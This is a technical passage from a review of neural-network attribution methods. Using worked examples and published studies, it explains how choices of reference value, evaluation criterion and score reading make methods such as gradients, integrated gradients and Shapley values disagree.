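To prove that such criteria can conflict, the researchers build a model with four on/off inputs. Its output is 20 when all four are on, and switching off one input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. They evaluate three possible explanations, each of which gives every input a score, using three measures. Infidelity is the average squared difference between these scores and the four drops. Sufficiency is the drop when only the two highest-scoring inputs stay on. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are switched off.

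| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins on one criterion. Every input affects the output here, so irrelevant inputs cannot be the cause of the disagreement. The example proves that the criteria can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers chose the model and the explanations to produce a conflict. It also shows that the choice of criterion can determine the winner in advance. This version of infidelity measures the distance from the occlusion scores, and the explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) consists of those scores, so no other explanation could score better on it.

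Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should match the model's behaviour, but a list of scores does not specify which behaviour it describes. The list might be a prediction of what happens when each input changes, a ranking, or a claim that the top inputs are enough. They distinguish this ambiguity from measurement error, where two procedures estimate the same quantity and at least one estimates it badly. Better measurement can fix that error, but it cannot determine which quantity someone needs.

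Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed computing Shapley values against an approved applicant's profile and naming the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, with every factor at a favourable 75th percentile.

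They find the treatment of interactions harder to justify. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the interacting factors 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

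Replacing one factor at a time is not a general solution either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. They advise evaluators to state their choices and justify them by what the explanation claims, which rules govern it and what it is for.

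This advice is sound, but it should not be used to excuse any result a favoured method produces. For a comparison on clean data, it means choosing the criterion before seeing the scores and matching it to the method's formula. Estimated Shapley values should match exact Shapley values for the same reference, and a low score on a test that removes one input at a time is not evidence against them.

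### Checks before interpreting a disagreement

The first check is whether both programs explain the same output. With zero as the reference, the Shapley values for our function are (2, 3, 3). If f passes through a sigmoid and the program explains the resulting probability, they become about (0.25, 0.12, 0.12). The two sets of values have a correlation of −1, even though the method, input and reference are the same. Switching on x₁ alone already raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, so the product can add little more.

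The units of the input have to match too. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a program has to combine three scores into one for each pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this, including different treatments of negative scores, and reported the best result for each method and measure. That is a fair way to find out what each method can achieve, but when methods are compared with each other, different rules for combining scores could be enough to make them disagree.

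Methods that use random samples need repeated runs. Suppose we estimate the Shapley values of our function from ten random orders of the inputs. In each order, whichever of x₂ and x₃ comes later receives the full 6, so the split between them is as random as ten coin tosses. In about a third of runs, x₂ or x₃ scores below x₁, although both should score above it. With 100 orders, this happens in about one run in a thousand. Checking completeness does not reveal the problem, because the scores add up to 8 in every run. A researcher should therefore run each method several times with different random seeds and measure how well its scores agree across runs. If LIME's scores agree no better across runs than they agree with KernelSHAP's, the difference between the two methods may be noise.

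For small datasets, exact values are better still. With four inputs and one reference, computing them takes 2⁴ = 16 evaluations of the network, one for each combination of original and reference values. Averaging over several references normally multiplies the number of evaluations. If the inputs are binary, however, every combination of a case and a reference is one of the same 16 rows, so the researcher can store the 16 outputs and reuse them. If the average of many sampled runs differs from the exact values by more than chance can explain, the program has an error or computes a different quantity.

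### The random-weights test

A method might also produce scores that have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed the random-weights experiment mentioned earlier to detect this. They randomised the weights either cumulatively, from the output layer down, or in one layer at a time. If the scores hardly change, they can't explain what the network learned. In a companion test, they trained a second network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its explanations with those of the original network.

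Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. On a large image classifier, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

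This happens because these methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference. A black pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the weights are, so the image itself is visible in the scores. Clean data coded as −1 and 1 largely avoid this effect because multiplying by the input changes only the signs of the scores, so gradient times input has the same absolute scores as the gradient.

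*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Its images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. The failures on ordinary photographs may therefore be due to the data as well as the method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that random noise scores nearly perfectly on the test under a common measure of image similarity, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. A method can therefore do better just by being noisier. They also note that a network with random upper layers keeps some of its behaviour. If part of an image has no effect on the lower layers, it still has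 no effect on the output. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising a layer may barely affect the output, so a faithful explanation should stay similar.

In experiments by Binder and colleagues on 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient-based methods on the random-weights test but better on the removal test, which replaced high-scoring regions with blurred ones. The removal test has its own problems, as the researchers acknowledge, so these results do not show which test is right. Five of the six researchers had helped to develop LRP. But their proof about noise does not depend on these experiments, and it supports their advice to use the random-weights test only as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights affect the explanation.

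Used that way, the test suits small clean datasets well. The researcher can randomise every layer, which avoids the problem of unchanged lower layers, and most small networks have no skip connections. But with three inputs, two unrelated rankings are identical one time in six, so the test needs many random networks and many cases. The test is also an easy way to discover that a program has loaded the wrong network.

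### Whether agreement is evidence of faithfulness

Some researchers consider an explanation more credible when more methods support it. Jukić and colleagues assume that a trained model has only one correct ranking of its inputs, which would mean that when methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. The example of the two investments contradicts this, because sensitivity and contribution gave opposite rankings and both were correct.

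They then tried to raise agreement by changing how they trained two text classifiers, a recurrent network and the small transformer DistilBERT, on four datasets. They used two training penalties, neither of which rewards agreement directly. Conicity pushes the network's internal representations of the words in a sentence apart, and tying keeps each representation close to the word it came from. They compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, and a SHAP-based variant of each.

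Tying raised the average Pearson correlation between methods on every dataset. For DistilBERT, it rose from 0.28–0.36 to 0.51–0.60, with little change in accuracy. Conicity had mixed effects, and on film reviews it lowered the recurrent network's average from 0.72 to 0.64. Some of the agreement also came from the methods themselves. DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant had a correlation of 1.00 on the recurrent network before any penalty, so that pair added no evidence.

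Higher agreement after such training does not show that the explanations became more faithful, because the penalty changes the model, not the methods. Consider f = 2x₁ + c · x₂x₃. At (1, 2, 3), gradient times input gives (2, 6c, 6c) and integrated gradients from zero gives (2, 3c, 3c). Reducing c from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the difference for both x₂ and x₃ from 3 to 0.3. Gradient times input still counts the product twice, but the product now contributes less to the output. A penalty that makes a network more nearly linear would have the same effect. Two methods that share an error could also agree more closely without either improving.

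The simpler model may still be worth having if it predicts equally well and several explanation methods give the same answer, because its users then have less reason to worry about which method to choose. But that agreement applies only to the new model and doesn't make explanations of the old one any more reliable.

Jukić and colleagues also found that the methods agreed least on texts that the network learned quickly. Without a penalty, the average correlation was between 0.24 and 0.34 for these texts and between 0.36 and 0.50 for ambiguous ones. They suggest that an easy text contains plenty of evidence for the correct label, so small changes hardly affect the output and give the methods little information. If so, low agreement can occur on the predictions that the model gets right most reliably, which makes it a poor sign of a bad prediction.

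They acknowledge that evaluation by agreement assumes that most methods are close to the truth, which they could not verify without ground truth. With clean data, a researcher could check this by training networks with and without the penalty on the same truth table, computing exact Shapley values for each network, and measuring each method's error as well as the agreement. If agreement rises while the errors, as a share of the total change in output, stay the same, the methods have become more alike but not more accurate.

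## Finding disagreements caused by the quantity measured and the reference value

Repeated runs and exact calculation can rule out computational error. If two methods still disagree on clean data, they may be computing different quantities or measuring from different reference values. Koenen and Wright tested this explanation with the additive simulations described earlier, most of which had no irrelevant inputs.

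### Four kinds of score for one model

Their opening example is a sum of four effects:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

Their four groups of attribution methods, mentioned earlier, include the following:

- Sensitivity: the plain gradient and SmoothGrad
- Built-in reference, usually zero: gradient times input and LRP
- Chosen reference: integrated gradients and DeepLIFT
- Average prediction as the reference: Shapley-based methods such as DeepSHAP

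X₂ has a mean of 2 and a coefficient of 1, so its contribution relative to a reference r is X₂ − r. With zero as the reference, the score is X₂ itself, which averages about 2 over the data. With the mean as the reference, the score is X₂ − 2, which averages about 0. The gradient is 1 in every case. All three describe the same network correctly, but someone who averaged the contribution scores could conclude that X₂ strongly raises the output or that it has no effect, depending on the reference.

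The choice also changes the scores within a single case. Suppose X₁, X₃ and X₄ average zero, X₃ has a variance of 1, and a network has learned the formula perfectly. The network outputs 1.75 for the case (1, 1.5, 0.5, −1).

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Not a share of the output |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 1.75 |
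| Integrated gradients from the mean | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Shapley values averaged over the data | 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1.25 |

X₂ has the highest score when the reference is zero and a negative score when the reference is the mean, because its value of 1.5 is above zero but below the mean.

The last two rows give X₃ opposite signs because they compare the case with the average in different ways. Integrated gradients from the mean compares 0.25 with the square of the average X₃, which is 0, while the Shapley values compare 0.25 with the average of X₃², which is 1. The two comparisons are the same for linear effects, but for curved effects "relative to the average" is ambiguous.

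Gradient times input gives X₃ a score of 0.5, twice its contribution measured from a reference value of zero, because it treats the slope as constant, as it did with x² earlier. Changing the reference value would not remove this error.

### Twelve inputs that all matter

In the main experiments, Koenen and Wright used twelve relevant inputs and repeated the simulation 200 times. They tried different ways of scaling continuous inputs and of encoding categories as numbers. They also used the unequal effects described earlier. For each input, they calculated the correlation across cases between a method's scores and the input's true effects.

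Plain gradients failed this test. Most other methods matched the true effects, and therefore each other, once the inputs were centred (each shifted to average zero).

The gradient fails this test because it measures sensitivity to an input, while the test checks how well a method tracks the input's contribution. An input with the effect 0.4x has a constant gradient of 0.4, but its contribution varies with x. A constant can't correlate with anything, so only small irregularities in the trained network determine the result. If the effect is x², the gradient is 2x, which is uncorrelated with x² when x is spread symmetrically around zero. The gradient can therefore fail even when it measures sensitivity exactly.

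Centring probably helps because a trained network's gradient varies slightly from case to case, and gradient times input multiplies this variation by the size of the input. If the gradient were the same in every case, centring would only shift the scores by a constant, which correlation ignores. Suppose an input has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and its gradient varies randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between gradient times input and the true effect is then about 0.71, and centring the input raises it to 0.995.

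Similar arithmetic applies to inputs with weak effects. If the coefficient is 0.1 and the gradient still varies by 0.1, the correlation is only about 0.71, even with a centred input. An explanation method may therefore be accurate about the network's behaviour and still have a low correlation for a weak effect, because the network learned that effect imprecisely.

Encoding a categorical variable can also set the reference without the user noticing. A common encoding represents a variable with three levels as two columns and codes the third level as (0, 0). Gradient times input always gives that level a score of zero, so it becomes the reference for the other two.

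### Why the ranking of methods reversed

Koenen and Wright then ran a version with twenty inputs, ten of which had no effect, and repeated it 500 times. They also scored the methods differently, taking the ten highest-scoring inputs each time and calculating the F1 score against the ten relevant ones. Because both lists have ten entries, F1 here is the share of selected inputs that are relevant. Plain gradients, which had failed before, now separated relevant from irrelevant inputs very well.

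For a linear effect, the gradient is close to the coefficient in every case. This made its correlation poor, but it is an advantage here because relevant inputs always score well above zero and irrelevant ones always score near zero. A relevance method multiplies the coefficient by the input's distance from the reference. When a relevant input is near its reference, its score is therefore almost zero and can fall below that of an irrelevant input.

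For example, suppose a relevant input has a coefficient of 1 and the network has mistakenly learned a coefficient of 0.05 for an irrelevant one. Both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient always ranks the relevant input higher. A relevance method with the mean as its reference ranks the irrelevant input higher in about 3% of cases, even though it calculates both contributions exactly. Ten relevant and ten irrelevant inputs form 100 such pairs, so the method would put about three pairs per case in the wrong order.

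Both the data and the score changed, but the new score caused the reversal. The irrelevant inputs only made that score usable. If Koenen and Wright had kept using correlation on the new data, the gradient would almost certainly have failed again on the ten relevant inputs. For the other ten, the correlation would have been undefined, because their true effect is always zero. If they had instead calculated F1 for the top twelve inputs when all twelve were relevant, every method would have scored 1.

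Both results are correct for what they measure. Correlation measures how well a score follows an input's contribution from case to case, and F1 measures how well the method finds the inputs the model uses at all. The gradient's good result on F1 also depends on the shape of the effects. The gradient would miss an input with a squared effect whenever that input was close to zero, because the effect's slope is nearly zero there.

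### How much the reference explains

Koenen and Wright conclude by elimination that disagreement between methods comes mainly from their different references. For a linear effect, changing the reference shifts an input's score by the same amount in every case, which leaves correlation across cases unchanged. In the example, the scores for X₂ measured from zero and from the mean can have opposite signs, but their correlation across cases is exactly 1. If methods that rank inputs differently within a case nearly all correlate with the true effects across cases, they must differ in some way that doesn't affect that correlation.

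But correlation is also unaffected by scale. Gradient times input doubles the contribution of X₃² and still correlates perfectly with it. A high correlation therefore cannot show whether two methods differ because they use different references or because one gets the size of the contribution wrong. The direct test is to recompute both methods with the same reference and see whether the difference disappears.

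The data also left few other possible causes. As explained earlier, integrated gradients and Shapley values must agree on a sum of separate effects when they use the same reference, so only a difference in reference or an error in computation can make them disagree there.

A network trained on additive data is only approximately additive. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) measures how much disagreement this introduces between the two methods. The researchers generated 10,000 cases from a sum of five curves plus noise, with each input between −1 and 2, and trained ReLU networks on them. They then compared the methods on 100 cases, using 0.5 as the reference value for every input. The methods no longer matched exactly, but the researchers judged from histograms that the differences were not substantial. This supports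 Koenen and Wright's conclusion for additive data, since little disagreement remained once the methods shared a reference value.

Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations had no interactions or correlated inputs, so the conclusion may not hold for other data. *GRANITE*, which Wright co-wrote, treats interactions and correlated inputs as the two main sources of disagreement.

Dependence between inputs can by itself make methods disagree. One model in *GRANITE* includes the terms X₃ + 2X₄, where X₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and X₄ varies around X₃ with a variance of 1. To score X₄ alone, a method has to fill in X₃. If it draws X₃ from the whole dataset, the average is 0 and X₄ scores 2x₄. If it draws only values of X₃ that occur together with the observed X₄, their average is added to the score. At x₄ = 1, the two scores are 2 and about 2.76. The methods still disagree because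 they replace the missing input differently, so this example broadens Koenen and Wright's conclusion more than it contradicts it.

On data with interactions, Higgs and colleagues found three groups similar to Koenen and Wright's. The signed scores of the sensitivity and built-in-reference methods were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02). Ignoring signs raised the correlations to at most 0.35.

### Changing only the replacement

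Image methods that cover parts of the input also need a reference, which is whatever fills the covered patch. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a July 2026 study by Anastasia Schlegel and Ronny Hänsch, shows how much this choice can matter. They trained a network to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images, using about 450 images from eleven floods. They scored each patch by replacing it and measuring how much the probability of water fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. They tried five replacements, keeping the network and the scoring formula the same.

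| Replacement | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image channel | Background appeared more important than water |
| Average background value | Water supported the prediction in some scenes and counted against it in others |
| One value sampled from the surrounding area | On average, much the same as the average background |
| Patch from another image | On average, much the same as the average background |
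| The same pixels in random order | Boundaries between water and background |

Water looks dark in radar images, so the lowest value resembles water. Putting it into a background patch adds what looks like a small, very dark pool, which disrupts the network's prediction and makes the background look important. The next three replacements gave similar heatmaps because most of the data is background, so a randomly chosen value or patch usually is too. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the heatmaps are right. Shuffling keeps the pixel values and destroys only their arrangement, which matters most at a shoreline.

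The researchers also varied the patch size, using squares with sides of 8, 32 and 128 pixels. Smaller patches got lower scores because they changed less of the image. A large patch over a narrow river combined the effects of the water and its banks in one score. Scores for patches of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same replacement.

The researchers then checked the heatmaps with a deletion test, which also needed a suitable replacement for the deleted regions. When they deleted regions by adding random noise, the network classified them as water regardless of what had been there, so they instead replaced water with average background and background with average water. Heatmaps made with the lowest value did poorly because deleting their top-ranked background regions had little effect on the prediction. Heatmaps that ranked water first did better, although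 replacing water with background may favour them.

None of the five replacements is wrong in itself. For example, using the lowest value correctly measures what happens when a patch turns very dark, but it is a mistake to read the result as the effect of removing the patch. Nobody knows which pixels this network should use, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the variation reflects the network's reasoning and how much comes from its reaction to strange images.

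### Aligning two methods and measuring what remains

On clean data, a researcher can measure how much of a disagreement comes from such choices by removing them one at a time:

1. Make both methods explain the same output.
2. Put the scores in the same units. A gradient has to be multiplied by the input's distance from the reference before it can be compared with a contribution.
3. Give both methods the same reference, either one point or the same set of points.
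4. Recompute both with enough steps or samples, and compare the absolute differences before and after.

In the four-input example, gradient times input gives scores of (1, 1.5, 0.5, −1), and integrated gradients from the mean gives (1, −0.5, 0.25, −1). The absolute differences add up to 2.25. To give both methods the same reference, we multiply the gradient by each input's distance from its mean, which changes the gradient scores to (1, −0.5, 0.5, −1). The remaining difference is 0.25, all on X₃. The different references therefore caused 89% of the original disagreement, and the other 11% comes from using one slope to describe a curved effect.

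Integrated gradients from zero and the Shapley values averaged over the data differ by 3 in total, 2 on X₂ and 1 on X₃. If we run integrated gradients from every point in the dataset and average the results, the difference disappears. In this case the choice of reference value causes the whole disagreement, and neither method is wrong.

Under the rule from Sarpong and Commey, mentioned earlier, a disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same quantity and use the same reference value, so only the remainder matters. The rule can be too strict, but it works well as a default for unexplained disagreements. The difference of 2 on X₂ is just the distance between the two references and doesn't reflect how the network works. The remaining 0.25 on X₃ is informative because it shows that the effect of X₃ is curved.

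Sarpong and Commey also consider a method's dependence on the reference a failure only if the researcher does not state the reference or presents the result as the one correct attribution. Otherwise, scores that change with the reference, as those for 2x₁ + x₂x₃ did, are correct.

Methods can share a reference that is unsuitable, as the failures with a black reference in AttributionLab showed. Sometimes several references are suitable, each for a different purpose. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) describes a network that estimates the average global temperature from yearly temperature maps. Changing the reference changed the size of the scores and their pattern on the map, and the paper recommends using different references to investigate different scientific questions. It also warns that a careless choice can create disagreements between methods that would otherwise agree.

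For logical data, the choice of reference value can determine whether an explanation is useful. When both inputs to an AND are off, the Shapley values are (0, 0) with an all-off reference and (−1/2, −1/2) with an all-on reference, so someone who wants to know why the answer is "no" needs the all-on reference.

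## Finding disagreements over joint and redundant inputs

Giving two relevance methods the same reference value removes most of their disagreement on additive data. The methods can still disagree when inputs act jointly, or when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, because they assign credit differently when a change in output depends on both inputs.

### Three gates worked by hand

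Two-input AND, OR and XOR are the simplest examples. Each has a smooth formula that matches its truth table when the inputs are 0 or 1:

- AND: x₁x₂
- OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂
- XOR: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The table gives the scores when both inputs are on and the reference is (0, 0).

| Gate | Output | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
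| OR | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| XOR | 0 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

AND is a product, so its scores follow the same pattern as those for x₂x₃ in the earlier example. Removing either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each input a score of 1, while integrated gradients and Shapley values give each 1/2.

For OR, removing one input changes nothing because the other is still on, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. The gradient for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is also zero. Along the line from the reference, the gradient falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½. Whichever input is switched on first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of ½.

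For XOR, the output is 0 because the two inputs cancel. Removing either one raises the output to 1, so each gets a removal score of −1. Along the line from the reference to the input, the gradient falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values must each sum to zero because the output is the same at both points. Changing either input would still change the output, so a score of zero does not mean that an input is irrelevant.

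Every number in the table is correct for what its method measures.

### Between the corners of the truth table

A trained network can match a truth table exactly and still follow a different formula for inputs between its rows. For example, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) matches AND on all four rows. With both inputs on, occlusion still gives (1, 1) and Shapley values give (½, ½), because both methods depend only on the rows of the table. But the gradient is now (2, 1). The unit is active only on the last third of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives (⅔, ⅓).

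The disagreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore shows that this network treats its inputs unequally between the training points. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* similarly notes that the gradient a network learns between the rows of the XOR truth table may not represent the logical function faithfully.

### Earlier tests on formulas and strings

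In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (University of Würzburg, 2020), Tritscher and colleagues ran eight explanation methods on networks trained on the Würzburg truth tables. They found that many of the methods failed even on XOR, and that on functions without XOR, performance fell steadily as the formulas grew.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated the test and counted how often a method's highest-scoring inputs exactly matched the relevant ones:

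| Method | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Two of these results probably have little to do with the gates. KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between 0.88 and 0.07 suggests that KernelSHAP used too few samples at its default settings. The results for gradient times input follow the pattern expected if off is coded as 0. The method can then find the relevant inputs of a two-input gate only when those inputs are on, which is one case in four for AND and XOR but up to three in four for OR.

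The researchers also measured the distance between scores and each input's degree of responsibility on random formulas, where lower is better. With ten variables, adding NOT and XOR to formulas of AND and OR raised the distance from 0.175 to 0.269 for sampled Shapley values, but lowered it from 0.146 to 0.122 for the plain gradient. They attribute the Shapley result to sampling, but the gate calculations suggest another reason. Both inputs of an XOR always have a responsibility of 1, and the gradient of the smooth formula is always 1 or −1 for both, but their exact Shapley values can be zero.

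*Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (Yalcin, Fan and Liu, 2021) starts with ordinary data, where LIME and SHAP named different top features for 1,527 of 3,916 poisonous mushrooms. To test which method was more accurate, the researchers generated strings of symbols from sets of rules. A string is positive if one rule produced more than a set number of the string's blocks, and the correct explanation is the symbols in those blocks. For example, with a limit of two, 11000000 is positive because it contains three blocks of 00, and the explanation is the six zeros.

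SHAP found more of the correct symbols than LIME, by 26% to 49% on average depending on the experiment. However, the random forests that classified the strings made mistakes, and SHAP's accuracy rose with theirs (a correlation of 0.62), so some of the measured error may come from the classifier. The ground truth also includes redundant symbols. In a string of eight zeros, any three of the four blocks would be enough, but the correct explanation includes all four. A method that highlighted only six zeros would therefore score lower for leaving out symbols that weren't needed.

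### How the ANDOR datasets work

Leonid Schwenke and Martin Atzmueller designed the ANDOR datasets to deal with both problems. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* introduced them in December 2024. An ANDOR formula has two layers. Its inputs feed an AND gate, an OR gate and an XOR gate, and a top gate combines the three results. A typical formula is

(A AND B) AND (C OR D) AND (E XOR F)

with two control inputs, G and H, that the formula ignores. XOR here means that exactly one input is on, which matters when a gate has more than two inputs.

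The top gate can be AND, OR or XOR, and the inputs come in three versions, which gives nine datasets. The simplest version has two on/off inputs per gate, and the second has three. In the third, inputs take four values, of which −1 and 0.333 count as off, and −0.333 and 1 count as on. This makes the task harder because raising an input switches it on, off and on again. Each dataset contains every possible combination of inputs.

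The researchers trained 33,600 small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers, including retrained ones, and applied 12 explanation methods. In January 2025, Schwenke and Atzmueller extended the work to 14 methods, 21 datasets and 404,880 networks. The new datasets use either a single gate with four inputs or two gates of the same kind, so readers can see how each kind of gate affects the scores.

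They state what they expect of the scores:

- An input with a higher score is more relevant to the prediction.
- If two inputs carry the same information, at least one of them counts as relevant.
- Irrelevant inputs do not affect the order of the other scores.
- No control input scores higher than an input needed to establish the answer.
- The inputs that score above the controls are enough to work out the answer.

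"Needed" here refers to the smallest sufficient sets described earlier. For example, if A is off in the formula above, that alone guarantees that the output is 0.

The measures follow from these expectations. Their names use "baseline" for the control inputs.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Needed information below baseline (NIB) | Cases in which a needed input scores below the highest control input |
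| General information below baseline (GIB) | Relevant inputs, redundant ones included, that score below the highest control input |
| Logical accuracy | Cases that a truth table can still decide after low-scoring inputs are hidden |
| Statistical logical accuracy | The same, but guessing the likelier answer when the table cannot decide |
| Full double class assignment (full DCA) | Cases in which the same visible gate inputs lead a retrained network to different answers |
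| Minimal DCA | The same comparison within one gate that decides the answer |

### How often needed inputs scored below a control input

No method met the expectations. On networks with 100% test accuracy, a needed input scored below a control input in 26% to 53% of cases, averaged over the two classes. The table shows the results for 10 of the 14 methods and how the researchers interpreted negative scores.

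| Method | Reading of negative scores | NIB | Full DCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Absolute value | 26% | 11% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Absolute value | 28% | 24% |
| Deconvolution | Absolute value | 32% | 8% |
| DeepLIFT | Set to zero | 32% | 11% |
| LRP-Rollout | Unchanged | 35% | 15% |
| Feature permutation | Set to zero | 35% | 14% |
| KernelSHAP | Set to zero | 45% | 6% |
| LRP | Set to zero | 46% | 31% |
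| Grad-CAM | Unchanged | 46% | 22% |
| SHAP-IQ | Unchanged | 52% | 12% |

Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. Deconvolution is an older method related to guided backpropagation. LRP-Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. Feature permutation replaces an input's value with values from other cases. SHAP-IQ scores groups of inputs.

Every method had trouble with XOR, but which gate was hardest depended on the method. Schwenke and Atzmueller ranked the 14 methods on all their measures combined. Integrated gradients came first on datasets with only AND gates, LRP-Rollout on those with only OR gates, and feature permutation on those with only XOR gates. Feature permutation's average rank was 3.5 on XOR, better than its 7.8 on AND and 8.9 on OR. This fits the gate calculations, because changing one input of a two-input XOR always changes the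 output. KernelSHAP did well on datasets that mixed AND and OR (average rank 3.9) but badly on those with all three gates (10.3).

Most methods failed more often when the answer depended on several inputs together, as when an AND outputs 1, than when one of several inputs was enough. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did the opposite. The researchers suspect that the networks or methods favour the more common class, since outputs that need every input are rarer.

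The measure itself may explain part of the pattern. A case counts as a failure if even one needed input scores low, so cases with more needed inputs have more chances to fail. With two control inputs, random scores would fail in 67% of cases with one needed input and in 96% of cases with six. The difference was smaller in GIB, which counts each input separately. The failure rates for random scores also suggest that even the worst methods did better than chance.

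### Whether a low score shows an unfaithful method

Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that the methods fail to capture all the relevant information. But a needed input can score below a control input for at least three reasons, only one of which is an error in the method.

An input can be needed and still have a Shapley value of zero. For example, when both inputs of an XOR gate are on, both are needed, but their exact Shapley values from an all-off reference are zero. If a control input scores 0.01, the case counts as a failure, even though the gate's Shapley values are exactly right.

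The network may also respond to the control input, as in the earlier AND formula with an added 0.1c. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect this but still expect a good method to rank the needed inputs first. This is reasonable if the needed inputs have large effects and the control input has a small one, but not if the correct score of a needed input is zero. Because their ground truth comes from the formula, it cannot show whether the network responds to the control input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find the same weakness in several earlier tests on tabular data.

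Finally, the method may be wrong, either because it estimates its target badly or because its design misrepresents the network. For Shapley-based methods, calculating the values exactly can distinguish these possibilities, and with eight on/off inputs this takes only 256 network outputs. If KernelSHAP ranks a needed input below a control input but the exact values do not, KernelSHAP's estimate is wrong. If the exact values also rank the needed input lower, the problem lies in the expectation or the network.

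A low NIB rate is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Guided Grad-CAM had the second-lowest rate, but it failed the random-weights test of Adebayo and colleagues. Although the images in that test were very different from ANDOR data, Guided Grad-CAM's good rank here is no reason to trust it.

The results are better evidence about how people can use the scores. Many readers assume that the highest-scoring inputs are the ones the answer depends on. On these small formulas, that assumption would mislead them in at least a quarter of cases, whatever the cause.

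### How to read a negative score

A negative score could mean that an input is less relevant than one with a score of zero, or that it is relevant evidence against the output. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore tried leaving negative scores unchanged, setting them to zero, and taking their absolute values. For each method, they kept whichever option gave the lowest NIB.

This choice can change how the inputs rank for XOR. With off coded as −1 and on as 1, XOR's smooth formula is (1 − x₁x₂)/2. When both inputs are on, integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each a score of −¼, while a control input that the formula ignores scores 0. The two needed inputs rank below the control input if negative scores are left unchanged, tie with it if negative scores are set to zero, and rank above it if absolute values are used. But if the method explains the score for "no", the correct answer here, both inputs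 score +¼ and rank above the control input in all three cases.

Much of the ambiguity disappears if the researcher always explains the score of the predicted class. A negative score for an input then means that the input counts against the prediction relative to the reference.

Choosing the reading by its result gives every method its best case, so the published failure rates are optimistic. It also makes the methods harder to compare. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients usually give similar scores on networks without multiplications, but here DeepLIFT's negative scores are set to zero, while integrated gradients uses absolute values. If both used absolute values, the gap in NIB would be at least as large as the published one, because the switch could not improve DeepLIFT's result. If both had negative scores set to zero, the gap could shrink or reverse. Some of the published gap may also come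 from the transformers, whose attention layers multiply signals.

### Class information in the order of the scores

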